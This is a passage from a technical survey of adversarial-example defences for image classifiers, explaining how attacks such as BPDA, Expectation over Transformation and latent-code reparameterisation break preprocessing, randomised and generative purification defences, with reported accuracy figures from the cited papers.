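They first reproduced the encouraging result on an Inception-v3 classifier, where the strongest defences kept more than 60% accuracy against an oblivious attacker. The new attacks reduced the strongest defence's accuracy to 0%, and the targeted attacks succeeded every time. All these results used the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues had considered.

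That budget limited the Euclidean norm of the change to 1% of the image's own norm. If a typical image has a root-mean-square pixel value of about 0.5, the limit is about 0.005 per pixel value, so the 0.05 in Athalye and colleagues' paper looks like a mistake.

BPDA can attack quilting without a faithful differentiable copy of it. The quilted image only has to look like the original, and a defence that feeds an ordinary classifier can hardly do without that resemblance. Guo and colleagues had expected quilting to resist smooth approximation because it involves a discrete choice of patch and a complicated search for the joins, and they were probably right that a faithful copy would be hard to build. In correspondence with Athalye and colleagues, they suggested that quilting may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how it works, but a white-box attacker does know.

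Other groups got similar results. *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021) ran 1,000 iterations of BPDA against an Inception-v4 classifier. Accuracy fell from 74% to 1% with JPEG compression as the defence, and from 74% to 0% with total variance minimisation.

The same paper proposes an ensemble of models with five non-differentiable transformations, and reports that it kept 60% accuracy under BPDA. It argues that an attacker would struggle to find one smooth function that approximates all five. But if each transformation roughly preserves the image, the identity function approximates them all. An attacker could also run each model with its own transformation and average the five gradients. Athalye and colleagues note that an ensemble of defences is usually not much stronger than its strongest member, so the 60% figure needs testing with an attack designed for the ensemble.

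### Pixel Deflection and the guided denoiser

The 2018 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) accepted papers on two more preprocessing defences that their designers described as secure in a white-box setting. Athalye and Carlini attacked both on ImageNet in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, using an L∞ budget of 4/255, smaller than the budgets in the original papers.

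Pixel Deflection replaces some randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones, then denoises the image. The replacement is not differentiable, so Athalye and Carlini used BPDA to approximate its gradient. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0%. Targeted attacks succeeded on 97% of images, even though an attack counted as successful only if the randomised system gave the target label nine times out of ten.

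The high-level representation guided denoiser is a neural network trained to remove perturbations before classification. Its gradients are usable because it has no rounding, randomness or long loop. Athalye and Carlini ran unmodified PGD through the denoiser and classifier together. Accuracy again fell to 0%, and this time every targeted attack succeeded.

BPDA was unnecessary against the guided denoiser, which was already differentiable. Its designers had computed their adversarial examples on the classifier alone, and said that their white-box attacks were "oblivious" in Carlini and Wagner's sense. The denoiser had therefore learned to remove perturbations made for the classifier without the denoiser. Once an attacker included it in the gradient calculation, it only added a few layers to an ordinary network that was still vulnerable. A preprocessing defence can fail under attack without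 having obfuscated gradients, and making g differentiable does not by itself make the system robust.

### Moving the output away from the input

After these results, some designers concluded that the weak point was the requirement that g(x) ≈ x. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, set out to break it deliberately. They listed four properties for g:

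- it leaves the classifier's predictions on clean images unchanged;
- its output is far from its input;
- it is random;
- it is not differentiable.

The second property was meant to make the identity a poor approximation of the preprocessing, the third to stop an attacker from finding a better approximation, and the fourth to block EOT, which needs gradients to average.

Their main design combines two operations. The first, feature distillation, is JPEG compression with a quantisation table redesigned for neural networks. The second, random distortion over grids, then divides the image into cells, stretches or squeezes each by a random amount, and drops whatever falls outside the frame. The image stays recognisable, but nearly every pixel moves. The root-mean-square difference between input and output was 0.19 on a 0–1 scale, compared with 0.03 for total variance minimisation and 0.015 for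 Pixel Deflection.

They tested it with targeted attacks on 100 ImageNet images, using a root-mean-square budget of 0.05, ten times the 0.005 in Athalye and colleagues' table. Against random resizing and padding alone, BPDA combined with EOT reached 100% targeted success after 50 rounds. Against the new design, the same attack succeeded on only 7% of images, and accuracy was 58%.

The argument has a gap, however, because an attacker only needs a stand-in whose slope is close to how g behaves, even if g(x) is far from x. Suppose g turns an image into its negative, g(x) = 1 − x, in front of a classifier trained on negatives. The output is far from the input, and using the identity as the stand-in would push every pixel in the wrong direction. But an attacker who knows g can use the correct slope, −1. Similarly, if the defence shifts a picture ten pixels to the right, the identity assigns each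 pixel the gradient of a different part of the picture, while the exact derivative moves the gradients back by ten pixels.

Qiu and colleagues treat the grid distortion as the differentiable part of their defence. An obvious attack would therefore run the full defence forwards, differentiate exactly through the distortion, use the identity only for the compression, and average over random draws. They don't report this attack. Their BPDA attack replaces all of g with the identity, including the distortion, for which the identity is worst suited.

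A semi-brute-force attack ignores the compression, uses EOT on the distortion and classifier, and periodically checks whether the result also fools the full defence. This in effect replaces the compression with the identity on both the forward and backward passes, which is normally weaker than replacing it only on the backward pass. The attack still reached 50% targeted success after 59 rounds and 90% after 7,424. After 10,000 rounds, which took just under 20 hours, accuracy was 8%.

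Qiu and colleagues think this takes too much computation to be practical, and they say in their abstract that the defence holds the strongest attacks below 7% success, which is hard to reconcile with their own 90% figure. A defence that only slows the attacker doesn't remove any adversarial examples, and Athalye and colleagues had already argued that limiting an attacker's computing time is not meaningful. Applying the compression three times did slow the attack considerably. It reached 30% success after 216 rounds but had not reached 50% after 10,000. However, this attack ignores compression, so it naturally does worse as more is applied, and the result is little evidence of how an attack that accounts for compression would do.

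Feature distillation is not a strong component. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, it kept about 40% accuracy by itself after 50 rounds of BPDA. *Countering Adversarial Examples* reported only 2% after 1,000 iterations, though on a different classifier. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested it against attackers who could query the defended system and train a substitute on its outputs. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, it did worse than no defence. On CIFAR-10, it did about the same as no defence or worse, except for a gain of 13.8 percentage points against the attacker with the most training data.

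*FenceBox* (2020), a toolkit of image transformations, includes the grid distortion and describes it as a way to invalidate BPDA. No later paper appears to have attacked the full combination, but the 8% its designers reported is already a low upper bound on its robust accuracy.

### Using an attack as the preprocessing

*One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (Xiao and Zheng, 2019) also moves g(x) away from x, by adding an adversarial perturbation to every image the defence receives. The perturbation is computed against a small separate network, which is trained beforehand and then fixed. Starting from a random point, g runs 13 steps of PGD to make this network predict the class to which it assigns the lowest probability for the image. The perturbation may reach 0.2 on a 0–1 scale, more than six times the attacker's usual 0.031, and is clearly visible. The main classifier is trained on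 images perturbed in the same way, so it can still recognise them.

Differentiating g means differentiating through an attack that applies a sign function and a projection at every step. Xiao and Zheng tried BPDA in two ways. Replacing the sign function with a smooth curve at each step worked when g took only one or two steps, but hardly at all once it took more than about five, because the errors from each substitution accumulate. Replacing the whole of g with the identity failed when the perturbation was large. They varied the perturbation's size by changing the small network. When the network was untrained, its perturbations pointed in no consistent direction, the average output lay only 0.005 from the input, and accuracy under the identity attack was 30.6%. After ten epochs of training, the distance was 0.130 and the accuracy 62.3%. With an adversarially trained small network, accuracy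 was 80.5%.

They also trained a network to imitate g, estimated gradients by changing pixels and observing the result, and transferred adversarial examples from versions of the defence with fewer steps. None of these attacks reduced accuracy much. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 0.031, the final system had 82.9% clean accuracy, 80.2% under the strongest BPDA attack and 78.1% under the strongest attack overall, which transferred examples from an independently trained network. An adversarially trained network of the same size had 42.7% accuracy under PGD. The defence took 82 minutes to train, compared with 460 for adversarial training, but needed about four times as long to classify an image.

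The identity attack's failure is informative about the identity attack. It is much less informative about the defence, as Xiao and Zheng's own comparison makes clear. They ran the transfer attack and two query-based attacks on the adversarially trained network as well:

| Attack | Adversarially trained network | Xiao and Zheng's defence |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from another network | 77.5% | 78.1% |
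| HopSkipJump (queries) | 72.1% | 82.0% |
| GenAttack (queries) | 78.4% | 81.9% |
| PGD | 42.7% | Not applicable |

The three gradient-free attacks overestimated the accuracy of the adversarially trained network by 29 to 36 percentage points. They could easily have overestimated the new defence's accuracy by as much, since there was no working gradient attack to compare them with. A transfer attack also beat the white-box attacks, which should not happen if the white-box attacks are effective. If the 78.1% figure is correct, a small network trained in under an hour and a half is more robust than the best adversarially trained model on RobustBench, which reaches 75.28%. That is possible, but it is more likely that the evaluation missed an attack that works.

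Some defences similar to this one have been tested more rigorously. Croce and colleagues re-evaluated nine defences that optimise something for each test image, several of which run a PGD-like loop on the input. They agree with Xiao and Zheng that attacks using the plain identity to approximate the loop's gradient become weaker as the loop gets longer, but they found ways to overcome this.

One is to use the images that the loop passes through. If the loop turns x into u₁, then u₂, and so on up to u_K, the attacker averages the classifier's gradient over all of them instead of taking it only at the end:

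$$\text{direction} = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_u\,\ell\big(f(u),y\big)\Big|_{u=u_k}\Big)$$

Croce and colleagues attacked a purifier that adjusts each image until the classifier gives consistent outputs for two altered copies of it. They used an attack that pushes the whole sequence of adjusted images towards misclassification. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell from the reported 51.02% to 3.7%.

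The other way is to attack a shorter loop and transfer the result. The "hedge defence" changes each image by up to 8/255, using 20 steps of PGD that push the classifier away from all classes at once, on the assumption that wrong predictions are easier to change than right ones. Croce and colleagues cut the loop to five steps, attacked that version with BPDA and EOT, and tested the resulting images on the full 20-step defence. On one adversarially trained classifier, the defence lowered accuracy under attack from 63.0% to 61.0%, whereas the original evaluation had reported 65.70% with the defence.

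A third related defence, the "anti-adversary", shifts each image in a direction that raises the classifier's confidence in the label it already predicts. Apart from rare numerical errors, this cannot change any label, so every adversarial example for the undefended classifier still works. However, the shift makes the loss nearly flat, which leaves PGD little gradient to follow. The reported robust accuracy was 79.2%. Croce and colleagues used an attack that uses only the classifier's final label, and measured 66.6% both with and without the defence.

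These results don't settle whether Xiao and Zheng's defence can be broken. Its perturbations are much larger than the hedge defence's, and its classifier learned from perturbed images. Its designers tried transferring from shorter loops without success, but did not try averaging over the intermediate images. Nobody appears to have published an attack aimed at the defence since, so the 78.1% still rests on its designers' own attacks.

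## Attacking random preprocessing

A random defence draws a new transformation t each time it classifies an image, so an attacker can't know which one the finished adversarial example will meet. But the attacker does know how the defence makes the draw, and can look for an image that the classifier gets wrong on average. *Stochastic Security* (2020) points out that this average is not random at all. The expected output

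$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big]$$

has one fixed value for each image, so a randomised classifier can have fixed adversarial examples like any other. The difference is that people usually have to estimate F and its gradient from samples, because there are too many possible draws to compute them exactly.

### Expectation over Transformation

Suppose the defence picks transformation tₖ with probability pₖ. The expected loss at x is a weighted sum over all the transformations. Differentiation works term by term, and the probabilities don't depend on x, so

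$$\nabla_x \sum_k p_k\,\ell\big(f(t_k(x)),y\big) \;=\; \sum_k p_k\,\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f(t_k(x)),y\big)$$

In other words, the gradient of the expectation is the expectation of the gradients. The same holds for continuous choices, such as a rotation angle, under mild smoothness conditions. When there are too many transformations to add up, the attacker estimates the right-hand side from m random draws:

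$$\hat g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_x\,\ell\big(f(t_j(x)),y\big)$$

In Expectation over Transformation (EOT), the attacker draws m new transformations at each PGD step, passes the current image through each one and then through f, and backpropagates every loss to the original image. Backpropagation reverses any shift in position, so all m gradients refer to the same pixels and the attacker can average them.

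Averaging the gradient over m random draws reduces its random error by a factor of √m. For a pixel whose gradient has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 across draws, one draw gives the right sign 54% of the time, the average of 30 draws 71%, and the average of 100 draws 84%. Athalye and colleagues found that ten draws per step were enough against stochastic activation pruning.

The attacker must also decide what counts as fooling a classifier whose output can vary for the same image. *Stochastic Security* notes that evaluations typically use 10 to 30 draws, and argues that an attacker should use enough to approximate F accurately before declaring success. Against random resizing and padding, Athalye and colleagues required ten misclassifications out of ten. This test is strict because an image that is misclassified on 90% of draws passes only about 35% of the time.

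An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly may succeed with one that fools only a small share of draws. If the defence classifies on a single draw and the image fools 10% of draws, ten submissions have a 65% chance of producing at least one error. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, by Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, calls this attacker perhaps more realistic in some settings but does not study it. Averaging many draws before answering protects against repeated attempts but makes the defence almost deterministic.

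### Random resizing and padding

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposes enlarging each image to a random size and placing it at a random position on a black background. The defence requires no retraining, and an Inception-v3 classifier using it still recognised 97.3% of the clean images it had classified correctly without it. Combined with an adversarially trained network, the defence came second among 107 entries in a 2017 contest. The combination scored 0.924 against 156 attacks, compared with 0.773 for adversarial training alone.

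Xie and colleagues recognised that the strongest attack would consider all 12,528 combinations of size and position, but called it "computationally impossible", arguing that fooling the classifier under so many patterns at once would take extremely long and might not converge. Their own best-informed attack used 21 fixed patterns instead. Four sizes were each placed in the four corners and the centre, and a fifth, the largest, filled the frame and so had only one position. They then tested the resulting images against new random patterns.

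| Attack, on Inception-v3 | Accuracy on the 21 patterns | Accuracy on fresh patterns |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, 10/255 | 30.4% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool (iterative) | 0.6% | 81.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner (iterative) | 0.6% | 62.9% |

The 32.8% that later papers quote came from the one-step attack. The two iterative attacks fooled the model almost every time on the chosen patterns but transferred much less well to others. Both look for the smallest change that works, which leaves little margin when the pattern changes. In another test with only four patterns, each a one-pixel shift of the others, Xie and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on three of them. Accuracy on the fourth was still 70.2%. They took this as evidence that padding is effective, but it could equally mean that the attack had overfitted to the three patterns.

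EOT avoids overfitting by drawing new patterns at every step. An attack with 1,000 steps and 30 draws per step computes 30,000 gradients for each image, while using all 12,528 patterns at every step would take 12.5 million. With EOT and a budget of 0.031, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.0%, and their targeted attack succeeded on every image. An earlier attack with a larger budget of 10/255 (0.039) had left accuracy at 32.8%.

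### A barrage of transformations

One response was to add far more randomness. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, combined up to 25 kinds of transformation in a defence called BaRT, including JPEG compression, added noise, swirling, cropping, colour shifts, contrast changes and denoising. For each image, BaRT picks several of these at random, gives each a random strength, and applies them in a random order. Ten transformations can be applied in about 3.6 million orders. The classifier also trains on images transformed this way, because otherwise it would misclassify many of them.

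Raff and colleagues reported accuracy under attack up to 24 times that of earlier work, "even after accounting for obfuscated gradients". A summary from the chip maker NVIDIA gives a top-5 accuracy under attack of 57.1%, the share of images for which the true label was among the classifier's five most likely answers. With ten transformations, targeted attacks never succeeded.

BaRT's designers tried an adaptive attack, using EOT for the randomness and BPDA for the transformations. They also checked for signs of obfuscated gradients and found no vanishing or exploding gradients. However, successive PGD steps pointed in nearly unrelated directions as they added transformations. The average absolute cosine similarity between steps fell from 0.28 with no transformations to 0.016 with ten, where 1 means the same or opposite directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The designers concluded that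 no single perturbation could work against so many transformations. But very noisy gradient estimates would also point in unrelated directions, even if such a perturbation existed.

Sitawarin and colleagues re-evaluated BaRT in 2022. The original code was not public, so they wrote their own version and trained it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. All their attacks used 40 PGD steps, EOT and a budget of 16/255, and differed only in how they computed gradients through the transformations.

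| Gradient through the transformations | Accuracy, 26 kinds | Accuracy, 21 differentiable kinds only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Trained stand-ins for most, identity for a few | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity for all | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where available, trained stand-ins elsewhere | 25.2% | 26.1% |

The first attack trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation, as BaRT's designers had done. Replacing those networks with exact gradients wherever possible halved the remaining accuracy. The non-differentiable transformations seem to have added little protection, since accuracy under the best attack was almost the same without them.

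### Why the trained stand-ins failed

Sitawarin and colleagues suggest four reasons. The clearest is that the networks could not represent some of the transformations. Each network had six layers that combined only nearby pixels, so an output pixel could depend only on input pixels up to about 11 positions away. BaRT's random crop cuts 10 to 50 pixels from each edge and enlarges the rest to fill the frame, which can move a pixel much further than that. The network then cannot assign the gradient to the right part of the image.

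Training may also have stopped at a poor approximation. The networks had learned from clean images, but during an attack most of them received images that earlier transformations had already changed. One poor approximation can also spoil the gradient for the whole chain of transformations.

The training target was also weak. It measured how close each network's output was to the real transformed image, and all the networks reached a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel. An error just under that limit means a typical difference of about 0.1, or 25/255, which is larger than the attack's whole budget. More fundamentally, BPDA uses only the stand-in's gradients, and this training never compared gradients.

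Sitawarin and colleagues recommend that future random defences use only differentiable transformations, so that other researchers can test them with exact gradients. Judging by the two right-hand columns of the table, a defender loses very little by following this advice.

### Reducing the noise in the gradient

Randomness can still hinder an attacker who has exact gradients. To study this effect separately, Sitawarin and colleagues built a new defence from 33 kinds of transformation, replacing steps such as rounding with smooth versions. They used an automated search to choose the transformation strengths and probabilities that made the defence most resistant to their own attack. For each image, the defence averages the class probabilities over 20 draws. On Imagenette, it had 89.0% clean accuracy and 70.8% accuracy under standard EOT, but only 6.3% under a stronger attack they designed.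 The 6.3% figure is for this tuned defence, not BaRT.

The stronger attack aims to reduce the variance of the gradient, meaning how much it differs from one set of draws to the next. A standard result for noisy gradient methods shows why this matters. On well-behaved problems, after T steps the error is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where σ² bounds the variance. Once the second term dominates, halving σ is worth as much as running four times as many steps. Neural networks don't meet the conditions of this result, but Sitawarin and colleagues found that attacks with lower variance were also more effective in practice.

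The first change is to the loss. Standard EOT computes a cross-entropy loss for each draw and averages the losses. The new attack first averages the logits and then takes the gap between the best wrong class and the true class:

$$\bar F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f(t_j(x)), \qquad \ell = \max_{c\neq y}\bar F_c - \bar F_y$$

With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient for each draw is the gradient of the logit gap multiplied by the probability of the wrong class. If that probability is 0.9 on one draw and 0.01 on another, the first draw gets 90 times as much weight in the average, although the attacker still has to fool the classifier on the second. Averaging the gradient of the logit gap instead gives both draws equal weight.

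This affects how much the attacker gains from extra draws. In 200-step attacks, standard EOT left 74.8% accuracy with five draws per step and 76.1% with 20, so the extra draws didn't help. With the same increase in draws, accuracy under the attack on averaged logits fell from 70.7% to 62.5%.

The second change is to apply the transformations in the same order for every draw within a step, while still varying their strengths. This biases each step's estimate, because it covers only one order, but different steps use different orders. With this change alone, standard EOT left 51.4% accuracy, compared with 70.8% without it. The variance of the gradient's signs fell only from 0.97 to 0.94, but this means their squared mean doubled from 0.03 to 0.06, because the variance of a quantity that is always +1 or −1 is one minus its squared mean. If all pixels behaved alike, a single draw would agree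 with the average sign about 62% of the time instead of 59%.

The third change comes from research on transferring adversarial examples between networks. A ResNet, the type of classifier used here, adds the output of each block of layers to the block's input, so the gradient can flow back through the block or straight past it. The attack halves the gradient that comes through the blocks. Sitawarin and colleagues expected this to help because attacking a random defence resembles attacking a very large collection of networks after seeing only a few of them. They also tried three other methods from the same research, which weakened the attack in at least some settings.

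Finally, the attack uses momentum. Instead of following only the latest gradient, it keeps a running total:

$$v \leftarrow \mu v + \mathrm{sign}(\hat g)$$

With μ = 0.9, a gradient from ten steps ago still has about 35% of its original weight, and the weights of all past gradients add up to ten. Each step therefore uses many earlier draws without computing extra gradients. The best μ varied between settings, so the attack averages six running totals with different values of μ.

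| Attack on the tuned defence, Imagenette | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% |
| Standard EOT | 70.8% |
| Standard EOT, same order for all draws in a step | 51.4% |
| New loss and halved block gradients, no momentum | 51% |
| Momentum, without the new loss | 23% |
| Full attack | 6.3% |

All the attacks in the last three rows also fix the order within each step. Momentum seems to have made the biggest difference, although the attacks may not all have run for the same number of steps. Even the full attack needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy levelled off, so using it for adversarial training takes a lot of compute.

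The improvement was much smaller on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where standard EOT left 33.8% accuracy and the full attack left 29.9%. The random defence did better than an ordinary network, which scored 0%, but worse than two adversarially trained networks, which kept 45.3% and 46.9%. On Imagenette, networks trained with the same two methods kept 37.1% and 33.2%.

### AutoAttack stops too early

AutoAttack lowered the measured accuracy of nearly every deterministic defence researchers tested it on, but it was the weakest attack in the table above. Even with ten-draw EOT, it lowered the tuned defence's accuracy by less than four percentage points. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.1%, about twice the accuracy under the full attack.

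Sitawarin and colleagues explain that each of AutoAttack's component attacks usually stops modifying an image as soon as the classifier gets it wrong. This saves time against a deterministic classifier, because an image that fools it once will always fool it, but a random classifier's error may be due to chance. If an image has a 5% chance of misclassification at each check, 50 checks have a 92% chance of producing at least one error. The attack would return an image that the defence normally gets right. An attacker should instead keep raising the expected loss after the first success.

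Accuracy was still 77.3% when every image that the defence misclassified even once during the attack was counted as an error. AutoAttack's mode for randomised defences, which uses 20 draws per step, was weaker than the standard mode and left accuracy at 88.6%. High accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence of a random defence's robustness.

### Breaking random defences without EOT

EOT is unnecessary against many random defences. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) repeated five published attacks using the original code but only one random draw per step. They otherwise changed only the number and size of the steps.

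| Defence | With EOT: steps × draws | Success | Without EOT: steps | Step size, with → without EOT | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping (Guo and colleagues) | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 0.1 → 0.001 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 0.01 → 0.1/255 | 98.4% |
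| Statistical detection | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 0.2/255 → 0.1/255 | 96.1% |

Gao and colleagues summarise this as using more and smaller steps, but only the last two attacks needed both. The attack on random resizing and padding succeeded with a fifth of the steps and the same step size, so an attack that the defence's designers had called computationally impossible took 200 gradient computations per image. Only the first two defences preprocess the input. Activation pruning and k-winners-take-all change the network's internal activations, and the last defence detects adversarial examples by adding noise. K-winners-take-all is also deterministic, and the original attack on it added noise to smooth out the defence's discontinuous gradient.

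Plain PGD can work here because it averages over its steps. Suppose the attacker has 300 gradient computations for the same noisy pixel as before. Ten steps with 30 draws each move the pixel a net 4.2 steps in the right direction on average, with a random spread of about 2.9 steps. With one draw each, 300 steps move it a net 24 steps, with a spread of about 17. The ratio of progress to noise is about 1.4 in both cases, but the 300 steps have to be roughly six times smaller to cover the same distance. This calculation ignores changes in the gradient as the image moves, but it fits the experiments of Gao and colleagues, who found that plain PGD worked better with small steps and EOT with larger ones.

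They also compared the two approaches on a defence that rotates each ImageNet image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way. Ten steps with five draws each and 50 steps with one draw each both succeeded in 100% of untargeted attacks and 99.0% of targeted attacks.

EOT did help when the randomness was strong enough. On pixels scaled from 0 to 1, Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 16 times the attacker's budget of 8/255. A targeted attack with 100 steps and ten draws per step succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw per step. With half as much noise, plain PGD worked well if run long enough.

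Sitawarin's results and Gao's are compatible, because the tuned defence produced far noisier gradients than resizing or rotation. Plain PGD with badly chosen steps could still fail against a weak random defence, so Gao and colleagues don't recommend abandoning EOT in evaluations. They want evaluators to tune the standard attacks first, because a break with EOT can give the false impression that the defence resists simpler attacks.

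*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* concludes that adding randomness rarely helps a defence unless there is a principled reason for it. One of its cases, mixup inference, blends the input x with randomly chosen images s before classifying it:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)s$$

For a fixed s, the derivative of this blend with respect to x is the constant λ, so the gradient for each draw is exact. Only the choice of s adds noise.

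### Robustness and invariance

Strong randomness has another cost, because a classifier also has to recognise clean images after the transformation. Designers usually achieve this by training it on transformed images, as BaRT does. The classifier then becomes more invariant to the transformations, meaning that its answer depends less on which one the defence draws. Gao and colleagues define perfect invariance as

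$$f(t(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{for every image } x \text{ and every transformation } t$$

where f here gives only the predicted label. "Every image" includes adversarial examples. If x′ fools f, then under perfect invariance it also fools f(t(x′)) whatever t is, so the defence gives no protection at all.

Gao and colleagues' experiments show the effect in partly invariant networks. On Imagenette, they used up to six of BaRT's transformations and measured attacks before and after fine-tuning the classifier on transformed images. Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy above 90%, but it also raised the success rate of a 200-step PGD attack without EOT to nearly 100%. Most of the robustness disappeared before clean accuracy had recovered, so stopping the fine-tuning early would not have avoided the problem. BaRT's full set of transformations is much larger, but they note that adding more does not always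 make the defence stronger, since one transformation can weaken another.

They ran a similar test on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise. At a standard deviation of 0.25, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy from 14.7% to 77.9% and the success rate of targeted attacks from 1.1% to 29.5%. At 1.0, clean accuracy rose from 10.1% to 56.7% and attack success from 0% to 12.3%. Before fine-tuning, the networks did little better than guessing among ten classes, so the low attack success rates are little evidence of useful robustness.

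### A worked example with Gaussian noise

Gao and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with inputs that are single numbers, x. Half the inputs belong to class −1 and half to class +1. Each class follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean equal to its label. The best classifier outputs the sign of x. An attacker may move x by up to ε, here 0.5, and the best attack always moves it towards the other class.

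Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Without a defence, clean accuracy is Φ(1) = 84.1%. An input remains correctly classified under attack only if it lies more than 0.5 on the correct side of zero, which happens with probability Φ(0.5) = 69.1%. Gao and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of correctly classified inputs that remain correct under attack, which here is 69.1/84.1 = 82.2%.

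The defence now adds a random number θ with mean 1 and standard deviation σ = 1. The sum x + θ has a variance of 2 and a mean of 0 for class −1 or 2 for class +1. If the classifier still outputs the sign, its clean and attacked accuracies are

$$\tfrac12\Big[\Phi(0)+\Phi\big(\tfrac{2}{\sqrt2}\big)\Big] = 71.1\%, \qquad \tfrac12\Big[\Phi\big(\tfrac{-0.5}{\sqrt2}\big)+\Phi\big(\tfrac{1.5}{\sqrt2}\big)\Big] = 60.9\%$$

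The ratio of attacked to clean accuracy is 85.7%, so by this definition the noise has made the classifier more robust. Retraining then moves the decision boundary from 0 to 1, halfway between the new means. Clean accuracy rises to Φ(1/√2) = 76.0%, attacked accuracy is Φ(0.5/√2) = 63.8%, and the ratio falls to 83.9%.

The last stage takes a majority vote over many draws of θ. After retraining, the classifier outputs the sign of x + θ − 1, and θ − 1 is equally likely to be positive or negative. Most votes therefore match the sign of x, and with enough votes the defended classifier becomes identical to the original.

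| Stage | Clean accuracy | Robust among correctly classified inputs | Robust among all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise, classifier retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The last column uses the usual definition of robust accuracy, which counts an input as a failure if the classifier got it wrong even before the attack. By that measure, the untrained noise is the worst of the four stages, and robust accuracy improves as the classifier becomes more invariant. The middle column appears to show a gain because the noise makes the classifier get many inputs wrong, and a larger share of those it still gets right lie far from the decision boundary.

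Gao and colleagues prove the general trade-off for ε = σ = 1. At those values, robust accuracy among all inputs is exactly 50% at every stage, so changes in their measure reflect only changes in clean accuracy. They acknowledge that they use "robustness" in an unusual sense and that the defence produces it by causing errors. The theorem is therefore weaker evidence against random preprocessing than it first appears. The last stage of the example doesn't depend on their definition, because the defence has no effect once retraining and voting have fully restored clean accuracy. The six-transformation BaRT test doesn't depend on it either, because an attack that succeeds on nearly every image leaves almost no robust accuracy under any definition.

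In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, a blog post about the work, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues say they found no evidence that random preprocessing works in the white-box setting. They make an exception for randomised smoothing, which uses noise to certify individual predictions, and accept that randomness can hinder attackers limited to a few queries.

A classifier could in principle escape the trade-off, because good clean accuracy requires invariance only on clean images. Gao and colleagues suggest looking for defences whose predictions vary only on adversarial inputs, or tasks that divide into independent parts. In speech recognition, for example, a keyword-spotting system could choose at random between frequency bands. If each band were enough to identify the word, and perturbing one band did not affect the others, the attacker would have to spread the perturbation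 budget over all of them.

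## Attacking generative reconstruction of the input

The usual argument for generative purifiers is that adversarial examples lie in regions of low probability, so moving an image towards higher probability should remove the perturbation. Most purifiers do this in a loop of tens to thousands of network evaluations. Such a loop distorts the gradient, and backpropagating through it can take more memory than a graphics card has.

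### PixelDefend

PixelDefend replaces each colour value in turn with a more probable one within a fixed distance of the original. This limit keeps the picture recognisable, but it also guarantees that the purified image g(x) is close to the input x, so an attacker can treat g as the identity function.

Athalye and colleagues therefore attacked PixelDefend using BPDA with the identity. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031, accuracy fell to 9%, compared with the 46% reported in the PixelDefend paper. The attacked copy used a newer model, PixelCNN++, because a trained version was available. This makes the comparison slightly inexact but is unlikely to explain the 37-point gap.

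### Searching over the latent code

Defense-GAN, which searches for the latent code z whose picture G(z) is closest to the input, has no such limit on how far it may move a value. Athalye and colleagues attacked this design by reparameterisation, which means searching over a different variable. Suppose there is a differentiable function h whose outputs the purifier leaves alone:

$$g(h(z)) = h(z) \quad \text{for every } z$$

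If the attacker only considers images of the form x′ = h(z), which the purifier g leaves unchanged, the defended system computes f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)). The attacker then no longer needs the purifier's troublesome gradient. For Defense-GAN, h is the generator G. A perfect projector would return any image G(z) unchanged, because G(z) is already the closest image to itself that G can produce.

The attacker then looks for a code whose picture is close to x but misclassified:

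$$\min_z\; \lVert G(z)-x\rVert_2^2 \;-\; c\,\ell\big(f(G(z)),y\big)$$

The constant c sets the weight given to increasing the classification loss relative to keeping the change small. The search starts from the code that best reproduces x. Each step differentiates through the generator once instead of through the defence's whole optimisation loop, so the gradient neither vanishes nor explodes. Athalye and colleagues ran 50,000 steps per image, which took less than a minute, and succeeded on every image.

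On MNIST, the attack needed an average distortion of 0.0027 per pixel, only slightly more than the 0.0019 needed without the defence. Some of this increase probably comes from the generator's failure to reproduce x exactly. The generator can therefore produce adversarial examples, so restricting the classifier to the generator's outputs does not remove them.

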